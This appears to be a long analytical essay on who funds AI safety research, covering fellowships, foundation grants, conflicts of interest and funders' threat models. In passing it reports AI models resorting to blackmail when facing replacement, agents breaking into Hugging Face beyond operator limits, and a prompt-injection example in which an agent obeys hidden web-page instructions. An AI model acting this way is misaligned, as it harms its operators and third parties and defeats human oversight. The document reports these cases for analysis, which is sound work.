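When a funder scrutinises grants less beforehand, evaluating them afterwards matters more. Coefficient mostly publishes selected successes and short database entries about its past AI grants. One entry from Open Philanthropy describes an "exit grant" that would give the Center for AI Safety about a year of operating support, but it doesn't explain why Coefficient was ending its support, which is what another funder would most want to know. Coefficient has been more open about its slow start on technical safety. It admits that it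 was late to recognise that more capable AI was making technical research more productive, and says it was glad that a smaller fund was already active.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and called for public reflection on what had gone wrong. Muehlhauser had said that one reason to work at Coefficient was its more than a decade of learning from past grants, including private information about their effects. Some of that information has to stay private, because grantees would be less candid if they expected their problems to be published. Coefficient could still publish the share of its older grants that met their aims, without naming the ones that didn't.

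The Long-Term Future Fund did worse in its last years and stopped posting grant reports after the first quarter of 2024. Its successor promises quarterly reports that break down its grants and assess their impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds asks donors to judge the new fund by these reports.

Reports of this kind will take longer to become informative about Coefficient's largest grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so even a frank evaluation could not yet show whether it makes such grants well.

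## Why do AI companies pay outsiders to study safety?

AI companies pay outsiders to study safety even though their own safety teams can study models that nobody outside has seen. When OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, the pooled fund that AISI leads, it explained that its own staff do the research that needs the strongest models and a great deal of computing, while independent researchers widen the range of ideas and find new directions.

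A company also stands to gain in ways that a foundation doesn't. It can hire the people it funds, use their results in its products, and point to the grants when someone accuses it of neglecting safety. It might therefore pay for the research even if the work did little for anyone else.

### Two fellowships

Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot Safety Fellowship to begin that September (OpenAI, 2026).

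| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Investigate some of Anthropic's highest-priority safety questions | Support independent safety and alignment research and develop new talent |
| Research areas | Oversight of very capable AI, resistance to attack, control, demonstrations of misalignment, interpretability, security, AI welfare | Evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable safeguards, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse |
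| Length | Four months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | Monthly, amount not given in the announcement |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support |
| Mentors | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI researchers |
| Internal systems | Fellows mainly use public models and tools | No access |
| Choice of project | Mentors propose ideas, and fellows choose and shape them | OpenAI sets priority areas, but the announcement leaves open who picks the project |
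| Expected result | Public output, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

OpenAI uses the word "independent" and Anthropic doesn't, but their terms are similar. Both companies set the research priorities and supply the mentors, so OpenAI's fellows are independent mainly in the sense that they aren't employees.

Under Anthropic's terms for its 2026 cohorts, each fellow costs roughly $125,000 for four months, including about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing but not the mentor's time. At that rate, 200 fellows would cost $25 million, or two and a half times what Congress gives the US government's AI testing centre in a year. The true figure may differ, since earlier cohorts may have had other terms.

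The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. A programme with fixed dates, a workspace and an application form takes longer than a few hours to plan, so the *New Yorker* report can't have been the reason for creating it, though it may have affected the timing of the announcement.

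Fellows in both schemes mostly work on models that anyone can rent or download, although Bengio and colleagues found that the companies' internal systems are more capable. A foundation could pay for the same computing, but would find it much harder to supply mentors who know from daily work which problems a leading developer is struggling with.

### Training the field or recruiting?

In the first cohort of Anthropic fellows, over 80% produced papers and over 40% later joined the company full-time, according to Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, a copy of one of Anthropic's advertisements. The company's later figures, for all past cohorts, are over 65% with "published work" and over 35% hired full-time. Later fellows didn't necessarily do worse, since some have had little time to publish or receive an offer, and "published work" may be a stricter measure than "produced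 papers".

This is a good record for a training programme. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience, and it has taken people from physics and cybersecurity. It says many fellows who didn't join the company went on to full-time safety work elsewhere.

Anthropic's fellowship also has a good record as a recruitment scheme. An employer learns far more about a candidate from four months of research than from an interview. If about 70 of the 200 fellows joined the company, the programme cost roughly $360,000 per hire at current rates. That is close to IFP's estimate of the annual cost of one employee at the US testing centre, and Anthropic also got the fellows' papers.

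The published percentages can't distinguish between the two explanations, because someone who learns to do safety research and then joins Anthropic's safety team counts as a success under both. The programme's effect depends on where the fellows would have gone without it. Anthropic could estimate this roughly by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of 200 fellows worked on safety after two years, compared with 45% of those applicants, the 15-point difference would suggest that the programme was responsible for about 30 of the 120 fellows working on safety.

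It would also help to know what fellows did before the fellowship and what those hired by Anthropic have done since. A physicist who moves into AI safety adds a researcher to the field, but a researcher who leaves a university safety group for Anthropic only changes employers, and the university has to find a replacement. Anthropic says the hires joined to work full-time on safety, but some may since have moved to teams that make models more capable.

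That last question is becoming more important. The programme's tracks for January 2027 include "ML Systems & Performance" and "Reinforcement Learning" alongside safety, security, and economics and policy, according to an advertisement from the careers office of USC's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026). Engineers use the skills in the first two tracks to make models faster and more capable, so Anthropic should report each track's results separately. Otherwise, someone adding up safety spending could count ordinary engineering.

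The fellows' results also benefit both the public and the company. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on its more dangerous models. Others wrote and released software that partly traces the steps a model takes to reach an answer. This software is close to a pure public good, because any researcher can now use it on the models it supports.

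A third group built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws. Defenders can treat the work as a warning, but thieves can also learn from it that automated attacks can now be profitable.

### The OpenAI Foundation's case for resilience

The OpenAI Foundation, which is separate from the company that runs the fellowship, has a broader argument for spending. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, now leads the Foundation's work on what it calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he compares AI with fire and electricity. Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities, until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity caused fires and electrocutions, but insulated wires, circuit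 breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national code eventually made it safe enough for a child to use a light switch.

Zaremba concludes that AI needs similar layers of protection, and faster, because societies had millennia to adapt to fire and decades to adapt to electricity. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now only one part of the problem. The Foundation has chosen four areas to start with:

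- Biosecurity, with priority for defences that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks.
- Cybersecurity, especially for important organisations that can't afford the defences large companies buy for themselves.
- Model safety, including independent evaluators, public systems for checking that models are safe in use, and alignment research.
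- Young people, beginning with independent research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

The OpenAI Foundation's March 2026 plan covered young people, biosecurity and model safety. The foundation had added cybersecurity by 1 June, the date that *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (Blockchain.News, 2026) gives for the resilience announcement.

The argument is strongest on misuse. A perfectly aligned model does what its user intends, even if the user intends harm. If one developer refuses to help such users, they may find an open-weight model that will, so better air filters and outbreak detection are useful whatever any single company does. The claim that this work is neglected is also plausible, since a small water utility can't pay for much security research.

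The comparison with electrical safety is weaker for loss of control. Faulty wiring burned down one building at a time, and engineers learned from each fire how to make the next building safer. If an AI system escaped human control, people might not get the chance to learn from it. Unlike electricity, an AI system might also look for gaps in the safety rules.

The history of electrical safety also suggests a different answer to who should pay. Zaremba mentions Underwriters Laboratories, the American body that tests electrical products. Fire insurers paid for its early work because they lost money when buildings burned. This gave them a direct incentive to want accurate tests, an incentive manufacturers did not always share. The example fits Trout's case for insurance better than it fits a model in which a foundation that owns part of the manufacturer pays for the testing.

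Another objection is that resilience grants could make a company more comfortable releasing a risky model, because outside defences have improved. This effect is probably small, because no grant so far comes close to making a pandemic harmless, and competition already pushes companies to release models quickly. A more realistic worry is that OpenAI will point to the Foundation's grants when legislators ask what it is doing about the dangers of its products, which may be a poor answer even if the grants are excellent.

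### Where the Foundation's money has gone

Zaremba wrote in June that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. On 1 October the resilience link on the Foundation's front page still led to his essay, and as of late November the Foundation had not announced the recipients in any of the ten latest posts on its news page.

At least one recipient, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, has identified itself. It received $17.2 million to expand a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The system reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so nobody has to guess which pathogen to look for. This funding matches the priority in Zaremba's essay, but it accounts for about an eighth of the $130 million. There is no public figure for how much of the rest goes to model safety, the area closest to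 OpenAI's own business.

The Foundation has been more open about other grants. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named some of the projects, including one that will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs drug molecules. In October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) introduced 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets that would share $50 million. There may be good reasons to keep some biosecurity details private, but they would hardly apply to a list of grants for research on young people.

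The Foundation's giving has grown quickly. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from 4 December, says that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The $130 million planned for resilience, if spent, would be equal to about 13% of that $1 billion. The only timetable Zaremba gives for the Foundation's $25 billion pledge, which also covers medical research, is "in the years ahead".

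These sums are small compared with what the Foundation owns. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* account of the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its holding in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That made the Foundation the largest American charity by assets. The holding included $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. OpenAI had put the stake at about 26% of the company, not counting those rights.

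American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year. On the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion stake, that would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply, and it can't quickly turn so large a stake into cash. But it could afford to give much more to safety research than it does.

Nearly all of this wealth depends on OpenAI. If the company's equity fell 1% in value, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than the total of all the grants it approved in those eight months. A grantee whose findings lowered OpenAI's value would therefore also reduce its funder's wealth.

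The Foundation can also make OpenAI's models safer by using its authority over the company. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the business. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at CAISI, to its board and to this committee. He also attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. If the committee delayed one dangerous model, that could be worth more than the whole resilience programme, but the company would lose revenue, and the Foundation would bear part of that loss as a shareholder.

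### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

The same problem affects many other donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) relayed an estimate by Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared with four or five Gates Foundations. He described the figure as a projection and not a commitment, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

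Anthropic went public on 19 November. Fortune reported in early December that the company's shares had fallen below the offer price within a week and then risen to about 45% above it. Staff at newly listed companies commonly have to wait months before they can sell their shares, so little of the money from the flotation has probably reached researchers yet.

Most of the $40 billion would go to other causes. But even 5% of it would give AI safety $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026.

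Safety funding tied to AI share prices tends to grow when the research is most needed, because the shares tend to rise when the technology is advancing and selling well. A crash would cut the funding, but it might also slow the development that makes the research urgent.

The drawback is that many of the donors would lose money if governments or public opinion forced AI companies to slow down. Some would accept the loss, and a number of AI company employees have publicly argued for a slower pace. But a group campaigning for a halt has to ask donors to fund something that would make them poorer. It is easier to ask them to fund work that makes AI models more reliable, which protects the public and could raise the value of the donors' shares.

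An organisation that wanted to avoid AI money altogether would have few other funders to turn to. SecureBio's detection team estimated that refusing OpenAI-linked money would have delayed its project by about six months. If it had also refused money from Coefficient and money linked to other AI companies, it would probably have had to shrink the work drastically or change it to suit another funder.

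### What happened when other industries paid for research

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed this evidence for drugs and medical devices. Industry-funded studies were about 27% more likely than others to find that a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment.

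A sponsor can get the answer it wants without corrupting an experiment. It can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a measure that makes the drug look good, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A reviewer who looked at only one paper might find nothing wrong with it.

The tobacco industry is a more extreme case. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with links to the industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The public gets a distorted picture whether the companies persuaded some of these authors or found and supported people who already agreed with them.

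AI companies have more complicated interests than a cigarette maker. They may publicise harmful behaviour by their own products, which a drug company would be unlikely to do. For example, Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic, in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When a model faced replacement or a conflict with its goals, it sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

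But that result also supports Anthropic's long-standing message that AI is dangerous and needs careful developers. A harder test of independence would be a fellow showing that one of the company's main safety methods didn't work, or that no company could train the next generation of models safely. Mentors propose the projects, so a fellow with such an idea would first have to interest someone whose job depends on the company's plans. The main bias to look for is therefore a shortage of research on whether the companies should be building these models, rather than false claims that the models are safe.

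OpenAI's policy grants raise a similar problem. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists recipients from across the political spectrum, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. They will study how AI affects the economy and society, and ways to deal with disruption. Another recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, works on monitoring for AI-designed biological weapons. OpenAI committed a total of $1 million to a set of new grants that included the Initiative's, according to Scientific American. Funding think tanks on both the left and right protects against party bias, but not against bias towards AI companies, since think tanks on either side might hope for another grant.

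Researchers could check for such a bias in AI safety much as Barnes and Bero did. They could collect papers that assess the same safety method, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and see whether the conclusions differ depending on who paid for them. A large difference wouldn't prove that money had changed anyone's mind, but readers could use it to judge how much to discount a favourable result.

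### Do the companies have to be involved?

The usual argument for working with AI companies is that safety research needs models, computing power and expertise, and the companies have most of each. Researchers who refused to deal with them would keep their independence but might work on problems the companies had already solved, or on models too weak to show the behaviour that matters. An academic may not know how a leading developer trains its models.

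This is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show that a company should choose the projects or pay the researchers. A company can give an outsider access to a model without doing either. The fellowships, by contrast, provide money and guidance but little or no access to internal systems.

An AI company can give outside investigators access while someone else funds them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which according to Stan runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Because most of Redwood's income came from a foundation, it could criticize OpenAI without risking that income. OpenAI still decided whom to invite and what they could see.

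Expertise is harder to separate from the company that employs the expert. Anthropic could lend a mentor to a university for a few months and let the university choose the students and the subject. Anthropic would lose some of its recruitment advantage, so its willingness to make the loan would help show how much it valued training for its own sake.

### Which safeguards protect against what?

A right to publish protects researchers' findings from suppression by funders. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, published in November 2026, describes a $2 million contribution to an international research network whose charter lets researchers keep control of their conclusions. The network will publish findings even if they are negative or inconclusive. This addresses one of the main problems in drug research, where sponsors could withhold the results of a failed trial.

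Fellows are expected to produce a public result, but that doesn't give them a right to publish whatever they find. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published, so up to about a third have not. Most of their projects may be unfinished or unsuccessful, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic could easily show what happened by posting a one-line description of every project when it starts and a short note on how it ended.

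The right to publish doesn't help with questions that a funder never asks, so someone else has to choose the projects. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is set up this way. Business Today (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that AISI oversees selection and that OpenAI has said its money won't influence the choices. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, also initially managed the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropies set up in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A company can still stop contributing if it dislikes the results, so this protection works best when the company pays for several years in advance.

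Unrestricted gifts let the recipient decide how to spend the money. The OpenAI Foundation's grants to community groups are unrestricted, and the groups can use any company's AI tools or none. Credits are more restrictive, because a laboratory can't use them to hire a critic or buy a rival's model. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' contribution to a new British biosecurity laboratory, worth up to £200 million, consists of credits and model access, not cash.

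Even an unrestricted gift gives the recipient a reason to stay on good terms with the donor. SecureBio has tried to address this by splitting into two divisions. Its detection division received the OpenAI Foundation's grant and keeps the money in a separate account. The other division has its own leaders and budget, and evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's. The grant's terms forbid spending any of the money on those evaluations.

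The pending grant did not stop the evaluators from publishing serious criticisms of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On several sets of questions, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then answered a closely related one that gave away the same information. One critical report can't rule out subtler pressure in future, especially as the detection team had asked for only one year of funding and may soon need more.

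OpenAI had paid for that evaluation too, as developers commonly do. But the need for access may put more pressure on an evaluator than money does. A company decides who can test its next model, for how long, and whether they can switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. An evaluator with a large foundation grant and full publication rights can still lose its access after one harsh report. Legislators could remove that pressure by requiring developers to give qualified evaluators access, as the EU's AI Act already does for the European Commission.

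## Which dangers does each funder put first?

Few funders of AI safety research publicly rank the dangers they worry about. Most list several, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from what they fund, whom they hire and what they would count as success.

The table compares eleven funders and programmes. An S marks something the funder has stated, and an I marks an inference from its grants, rules or staff. The table omits the general AI budgets of NSF and UKRI because neither agency names a danger that its AI research should mainly prevent. It also omits Longview Philanthropy because the donors it advises make their own choices.

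| Funder or programme | Harm named first | Expected cause | Time horizon | What counts as success | Budget and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Misuse and loss of control, side by side (S) | Attackers and misaligned systems (S) | Months for tests, years for alignment (I) | Governments understand the risks and have tested remedies (S) | About £60 million a year, implied in Nov 2026; £120 million more committed in Oct 2026 |
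| CAISSI | Cyber, biological and chemical threats to national security (S) | Rival states (S) and other attackers (I) | Around a model's release (I) | Useful evaluations, voluntary standards and American dominance of international standards (S) | $10 million appropriated for fiscal year 2026 |
| AI Forge | Military AI that fails when lives depend on it (S) | System failure, misaligned agents and attackers (S) | Projects of up to a year (S) | Reliable AI that operators understand, and companies that invest in the research (S) | Up to $1.5 million a project, planned as of Aug 2026 |
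| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | AI-enabled cyberattacks (S) | Mainly attackers (I) | To the end of 2027 (S) | Verified systems in use, and cheaper tools (S) | £59 million for mid-2024 to 2027 |
| Coefficient Giving | Extreme misuse, then loss of control (S) | Mainly misaligned systems, in its technical grants (I) | The next few years, with a hedge for longer (S) | Progress on the most important and neglected problems (S) | Over $1 billion in expected commitments for 2026, as of Sept 2026 |
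| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Human extinction (I) | Companies building AI that nobody can control (I) | Before much stronger systems exist (I) | Limits on AI, such as off-switches and liability laws (S) | $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 |
| Macroscopic | Misuse (S) | Attackers, and conflict between AI systems (I) | Probably long (I) | Advanced AI systems that cooperate (I) | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 |
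| Schmidt Sciences | No single harm (I) | System failure (I) | Years (I) | Foundational research on safety (S) | $10 million at the programme's launch |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience work | Biological threats (S) | Attackers and wide adoption (I) | "The years ahead" (S) | Layers of protection like those for electricity (S) | Over $130 million, awaiting final approval in June 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | AI too capable for people to oversee (I) | Misaligned systems and attackers (I) | Four months (S) | Public output, such as a paper (S) | About $125,000 a fellow, estimated from 2026 terms |
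| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | No single harm (I) | Attackers and system failure (I) | Five months, to Feb 2027 (S) | A paper, benchmark or dataset (S) | No amount in the April 2026 announcement |

The funders differ most in what they count as success. AISI succeeds if governments understand the risks, while AI Forge also needs companies to use its research. A fellow at Anthropic or OpenAI can meet the programme's aim by publishing a good paper, even if nobody acts on it. None of the definitions includes a measured reduction in harm, which would be very hard to show for a disaster that hasn't happened.

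Some causes are hard to classify. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page and an AI agent obeys them, both the attacker and the system have contributed. The US testing centre, the National Security Agency and the agency that defends critical infrastructure give a usable rule in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. By that rule, the hijacked agent counts as a danger from attackers, while an agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative counts as a danger from misaligned systems.

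### Inferring a threat model from a funder's choices

A funding choice is better evidence of which danger a funder puts first if a funder with different fears would not have made it. Suppose an observer thinks a foundation is equally likely to put misuse or loss of control first, and the foundation then pays for a test of how well an AI can hack. Perhaps 90% of funders who put misuse first would fund such a test, but so would 60% of those who put loss of control first, since an AI that escaped its developers would probably have to hack something. The chance that this foundation puts misuse first is now 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, up only slightly from 50%.

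A grant for a remote off-switch on AI chips would be much stronger evidence of which danger a foundation puts first. Suppose 40% of funders who put loss of control first would make such a grant, compared with 5% of those who put misuse first. If the two priorities seemed equally likely beforehand, the grant raises the chance that the foundation puts loss of control first from 50% to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real grants.

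Selection criteria are often the best evidence of which dangers a funder puts first, because the funder writes them before it knows who will apply. Coefficient's 2025 call for technical research focused on AI agents with goals of their own and AI systems that outwit their overseers. Neither scenario needs a human attacker, so the call is good evidence that Coefficient's technical programme puts misalignment first, even though its leaders name misuse first when describing the dangers in general. Eligibility rules are harder to interpret. AI Forge's lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents, which could reflect fear of rival states or just a defence agency's usual practice.

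Hiring can reveal a concern that published results don't yet show. In early 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a job, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, for someone to study how people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI agents. The advertisement described models of this danger as far less developed than those for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. The decision to create the job suggests that AISI is concerned about more than misuse.

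Staff numbers also limit what a funder can choose. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field from the summer of 2026, counted two people working on AI safety at the OpenAI Foundation and estimated that it would give $250 million that year. Two people can't compare hundreds of proposals in any depth, so their choice of grantees may depend as much on which organisations they can assess quickly as on which dangers they fear most.

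A funder's place in government is a weaker clue to its priorities. The AI Security Institute has moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates Britain's response to emergencies. The move fits a concern with national security, but ministers might also have wanted the institute's experts closer to the prime minister.

Published work can also be a misleading guide to a funder's priorities. The assessments that NIST has publicised in 2026 include two of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which suggests that its AI centre, CAISI, ranks rival states high among the dangers. But officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews, so it may have done much unpublished work on American models. The AI Security Institute published several studies of AI hacking in 2026, along with a report in May on whether AI systems will become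 harder to oversee. Hacking tests give clear scores soon after a model appears, so they probably make up a larger share of the institute's publications than of its work.

### Why a share of spending is weak evidence

A funder can't give the same pound to two causes, so its spending is some evidence of which dangers it puts first, but the amounts also depend on what each kind of research costs. A biosecurity laboratory needs sealed rooms, equipment and safety staff, while a theorist needs a salary and some computing. A government could consider loss of control of AI twice as dangerous as an engineered pathogen and still spend far more on pathogen research.

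A funder's mandate also affects how it divides its money. CAISSI's job is national security, so its lack of a large programme on job losses doesn't mean its staff think job losses are unimportant. A funder may also be willing and able to pay for work but have no good applicants. Coefficient says it rarely receives strong applications for the work it most wants done. A philanthropy that looks for neglected problems will give less to a danger that governments already cover, however serious it thinks that danger is.

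Spending is better evidence when one body divides a new sum between several dangers at the same moment, as Britain did in October 2026. HM Treasury announced four security programmes on 24 October, which make three groups:

| Group | Amount | Share of £415 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 40% |
| National Cyber Shield (£60 million) and National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (£70 million) | £130 million | 31% |

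EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that security programmes received £415 million of the £621 million itemised in the plan, or about two thirds. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described a £600 million package as security funding, so its headline overstates the security total by about £185 million.

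Biosecurity and cyber defence together receive 71% of the £415 million, and both mainly protect people against attackers. The money for loss of control has to come from the 29% that goes to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which also works on misuse. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* names both people who misuse AI to cause large-scale harm and developers who lose control of highly intelligent systems. Loss of control could therefore receive up to 29% of the package. If AISI spent a third of its new money on alignment and control, they would receive £40 million, or just under 10% of the package.

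The package therefore suggests that ministers gave misuse priority when they allocated new money, but it is much weaker evidence of which danger they think is worse. The £415 million comes on top of existing budgets, including AISI's roughly £60 million a year. The Treasury also doesn't say how many years each of the four programmes' funding has to last, so their yearly shares could be quite different from their shares of the total.

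Most of the £415 million is not clearly for AI safety research. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The other £65 million will strengthen disease surveillance and develop medical countermeasures for priority pathogens, which would be just as useful in a natural outbreak. The Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms, so it is partly industrial policy. The vulnerability centre will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Repairing them would also help against an AI system that attacked without human instruction, so the spending divides less clearly between misuse and loss of control than the shares suggest.

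OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. Including the credits in the package would raise biosecurity's share from 40% to 59% and reduce AISI's from 29% to 20%, although ministers' own allocations would be unchanged. The credits are better left out because £200 million is a maximum, their cash value is uncertain, and they reflect what the companies want to support.

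The shares also leave out societal harm. The Treasury put its £10 million a year for research on jobs and industry in another part of the plan, and the UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes a new AI Economics Institute that will study AI's economic effects. Looking only at AISI and the security programmes could therefore give the false impression that the British government had no interest in societal harm.

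AISI could settle the main uncertainty by publishing how it divides its budget between misuse, alignment and control. Rough percentages would do.

### Sorting grants by topic

An analyst can also label each of a funder's grants by subject. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted on LessWrong in 2024, did this and classified about 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money as going to evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did not produce the figure.

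The author downloaded the foundation's list of grants, kept those filed under risks from advanced AI, removed policy grants and sorted the rest into research areas. This took a few hours. The author labelled most grants from their names alone and warned that some labels were wrong.

The 68% was about $19 million out of only $28 million. Most of that $19 million came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. If the foundation had run the call a year later, its percentage for 2024 would have been very different, even with the same priorities.

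The total is also uncertain. Coefficient puts its 2024 spending on technical AI safety at roughly $50 million. If that figure covers the same kinds of grant as the analysis, the analysis missed about $22 million. The true share for evaluations would then be about 38% if none of the missing money went to them, and 82% if all of it did.

More worryingly, technical funding for everything except evaluations had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and was projected to fall to $11 million in 2024. The author divided the grants into "direct" work, such as interpretability and control, and "investment", such as training researchers and measuring what models can do. The author feared that the foundation would learn exactly when dangerous AI arrived without having paid for anything to stop it, and that developers might not act on the warning.

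Grant labels such as "evaluation" and "field building" can't show which dangers Coefficient Giving put first. Evaluation is a method that can be applied to different dangers. Cybench, which Coefficient funded, measures hacking ability and is mostly relevant to misuse, while a test of whether a model conceals its aims is about misalignment. "Field building" is even less specific. Coefficient says graduates of the mentorship programmes it funds have contributed to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control, so a grant to train researchers ends up paying for all three. A better analysis would label each grant by both method and danger.

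Coefficient Giving's portfolio has changed a great deal since 2024. It has publicised four large AI safety grants from 2026, to Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute. Only Epoch's grant, about 22% of the four grants' total, is close to what the 2024 analysis called evaluation. Coefficient picked these grants to illustrate its ambitions, so that share isn't an estimate for the whole portfolio. But the $160 million for Resolution alone is more than eight times what the analysis counted for evaluations in 2024, so the 68% figure is out of date.

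### Should funders wait for demonstrable risk?

In CAISSI's mandate, NIST asks the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", but this applies to what the centre tests, not to what the American government may fund. AI Forge, which the centre helped to launch, is explicitly more forward-looking. DARPA wants its control research to lay the groundwork for humans to keep control of AI systems more capable than today's.

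There is a good case for applying the stricter standard to grants too. A funder that asks for no evidence may pay whoever describes the most frightening catastrophe. Researchers who can reproduce a harm can also check whether a remedy works. Forecasts can also go wrong, as when ARIA designed part of Safeguarded AI around the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. It had to cancel the next phase of that work after developers released such AI openly.

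In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the US government to require insurers to put a price on the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. A funder could then compare an AI disaster with other dangers before any AI disaster had happened.

Terrorism is easier to price than a loss of control over AI, because insurers have a record of past attacks and can look up what a building is worth. For a loss of control, they would have to guess both the probability and the damage. Their estimates could still help funders. If ten insurers priced the same scenario and their answers differed a thousandfold, the average would be nearly useless, but a funder would see from the spread that research to narrow it might be valuable.

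The stricter standard also favours dangers that researchers already know how to test. AISI's job advertisement describes the risk models for loss of control as less developed. If funders held back from funding research on loss of control for that reason, the models would stay undeveloped.

People often mean different things by "demonstrable". Some mean that the harm has already happened. CAISSI can't be using that standard, because it lists biosecurity, where the worry rests mainly on laboratory tests and expert judgement rather than a record of AI-assisted attacks. A more sensible standard is that someone has observed the dangerous behaviour, in a test or in use, even if it did little damage.

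By that standard, some of the danger of losing control is now demonstrable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by October NIST, NSA and CISA had defined control incidents and near misses and issued ten voluntary practices for handling them. Officials were already moving in this direction in May, when more than 400 people attended a workshop on managing AI incidents. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together.

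These incidents demonstrate only the early steps towards the worst case, a system that nobody can stop. An agent that exceeds its instructions until someone shuts it down is still far from that. Researchers can't safely demonstrate the final step, so a funder who insisted on seeing it would never pay for work to prevent it.

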